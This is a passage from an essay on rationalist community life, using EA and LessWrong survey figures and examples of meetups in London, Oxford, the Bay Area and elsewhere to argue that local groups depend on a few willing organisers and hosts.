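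The closest thing to a measure of rationalist social life is a survey of effective altruists. In the *EA Survey 2024*, 26% of British respondents belonged to a local group, down from 34% in 2022. London had one of the lower membership rates, though 49% of its respondents put themselves in the most engaged category. This pattern would be expected if people took part mainly through work. But the Bay Area also had an especially low membership rate, despite its active social life. Elsey and Moss suggest that older members in established communities may stay involved without belonging to a group. American membership also fell, from 34% to 22%, so London's employers can't be the main cause of the decline.

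Work events couldn't replace meetups for most rationalists. Only 15% of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey worked or studied mainly in AI, and many of those presumably weren't in safety. A teacher or an accountant who likes LessWrong is unlikely to get into an alignment workshop, but anyone who reads the Astral Codex Ten meetup list is invited to the meetups on it, including people who hate the blog.

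Interest in AI risk doesn't depend on local jobs. Copenhagen's spring meetup was about existential risk from AI, and Edinburgh's monthly group chose three articles on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. About forty people spent a weekend together in Munich in March 2026, according to *Every ACX LW House Party* (2026), which retells participants' stories as fiction. Oxford has lost three safety employers since 2024, yet Oxford Rationalish advertises monthly socials and a fortnightly session for practising reasoning techniques. The notice is undated, however, and may be older than the closures.

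A simpler explanation fits these cases better than either account: local groups depend on a few people willing to organise and host. New York's group nearly lost its meeting space when two people left, and Seattle's reading group stopped after about six did. Safety jobs in London can help the local group by keeping such people in the city, or harm it by leaving them too busy to host. So far, one member's flat and one shared house have probably mattered more to London's rationalists than the office space in King's Cross.
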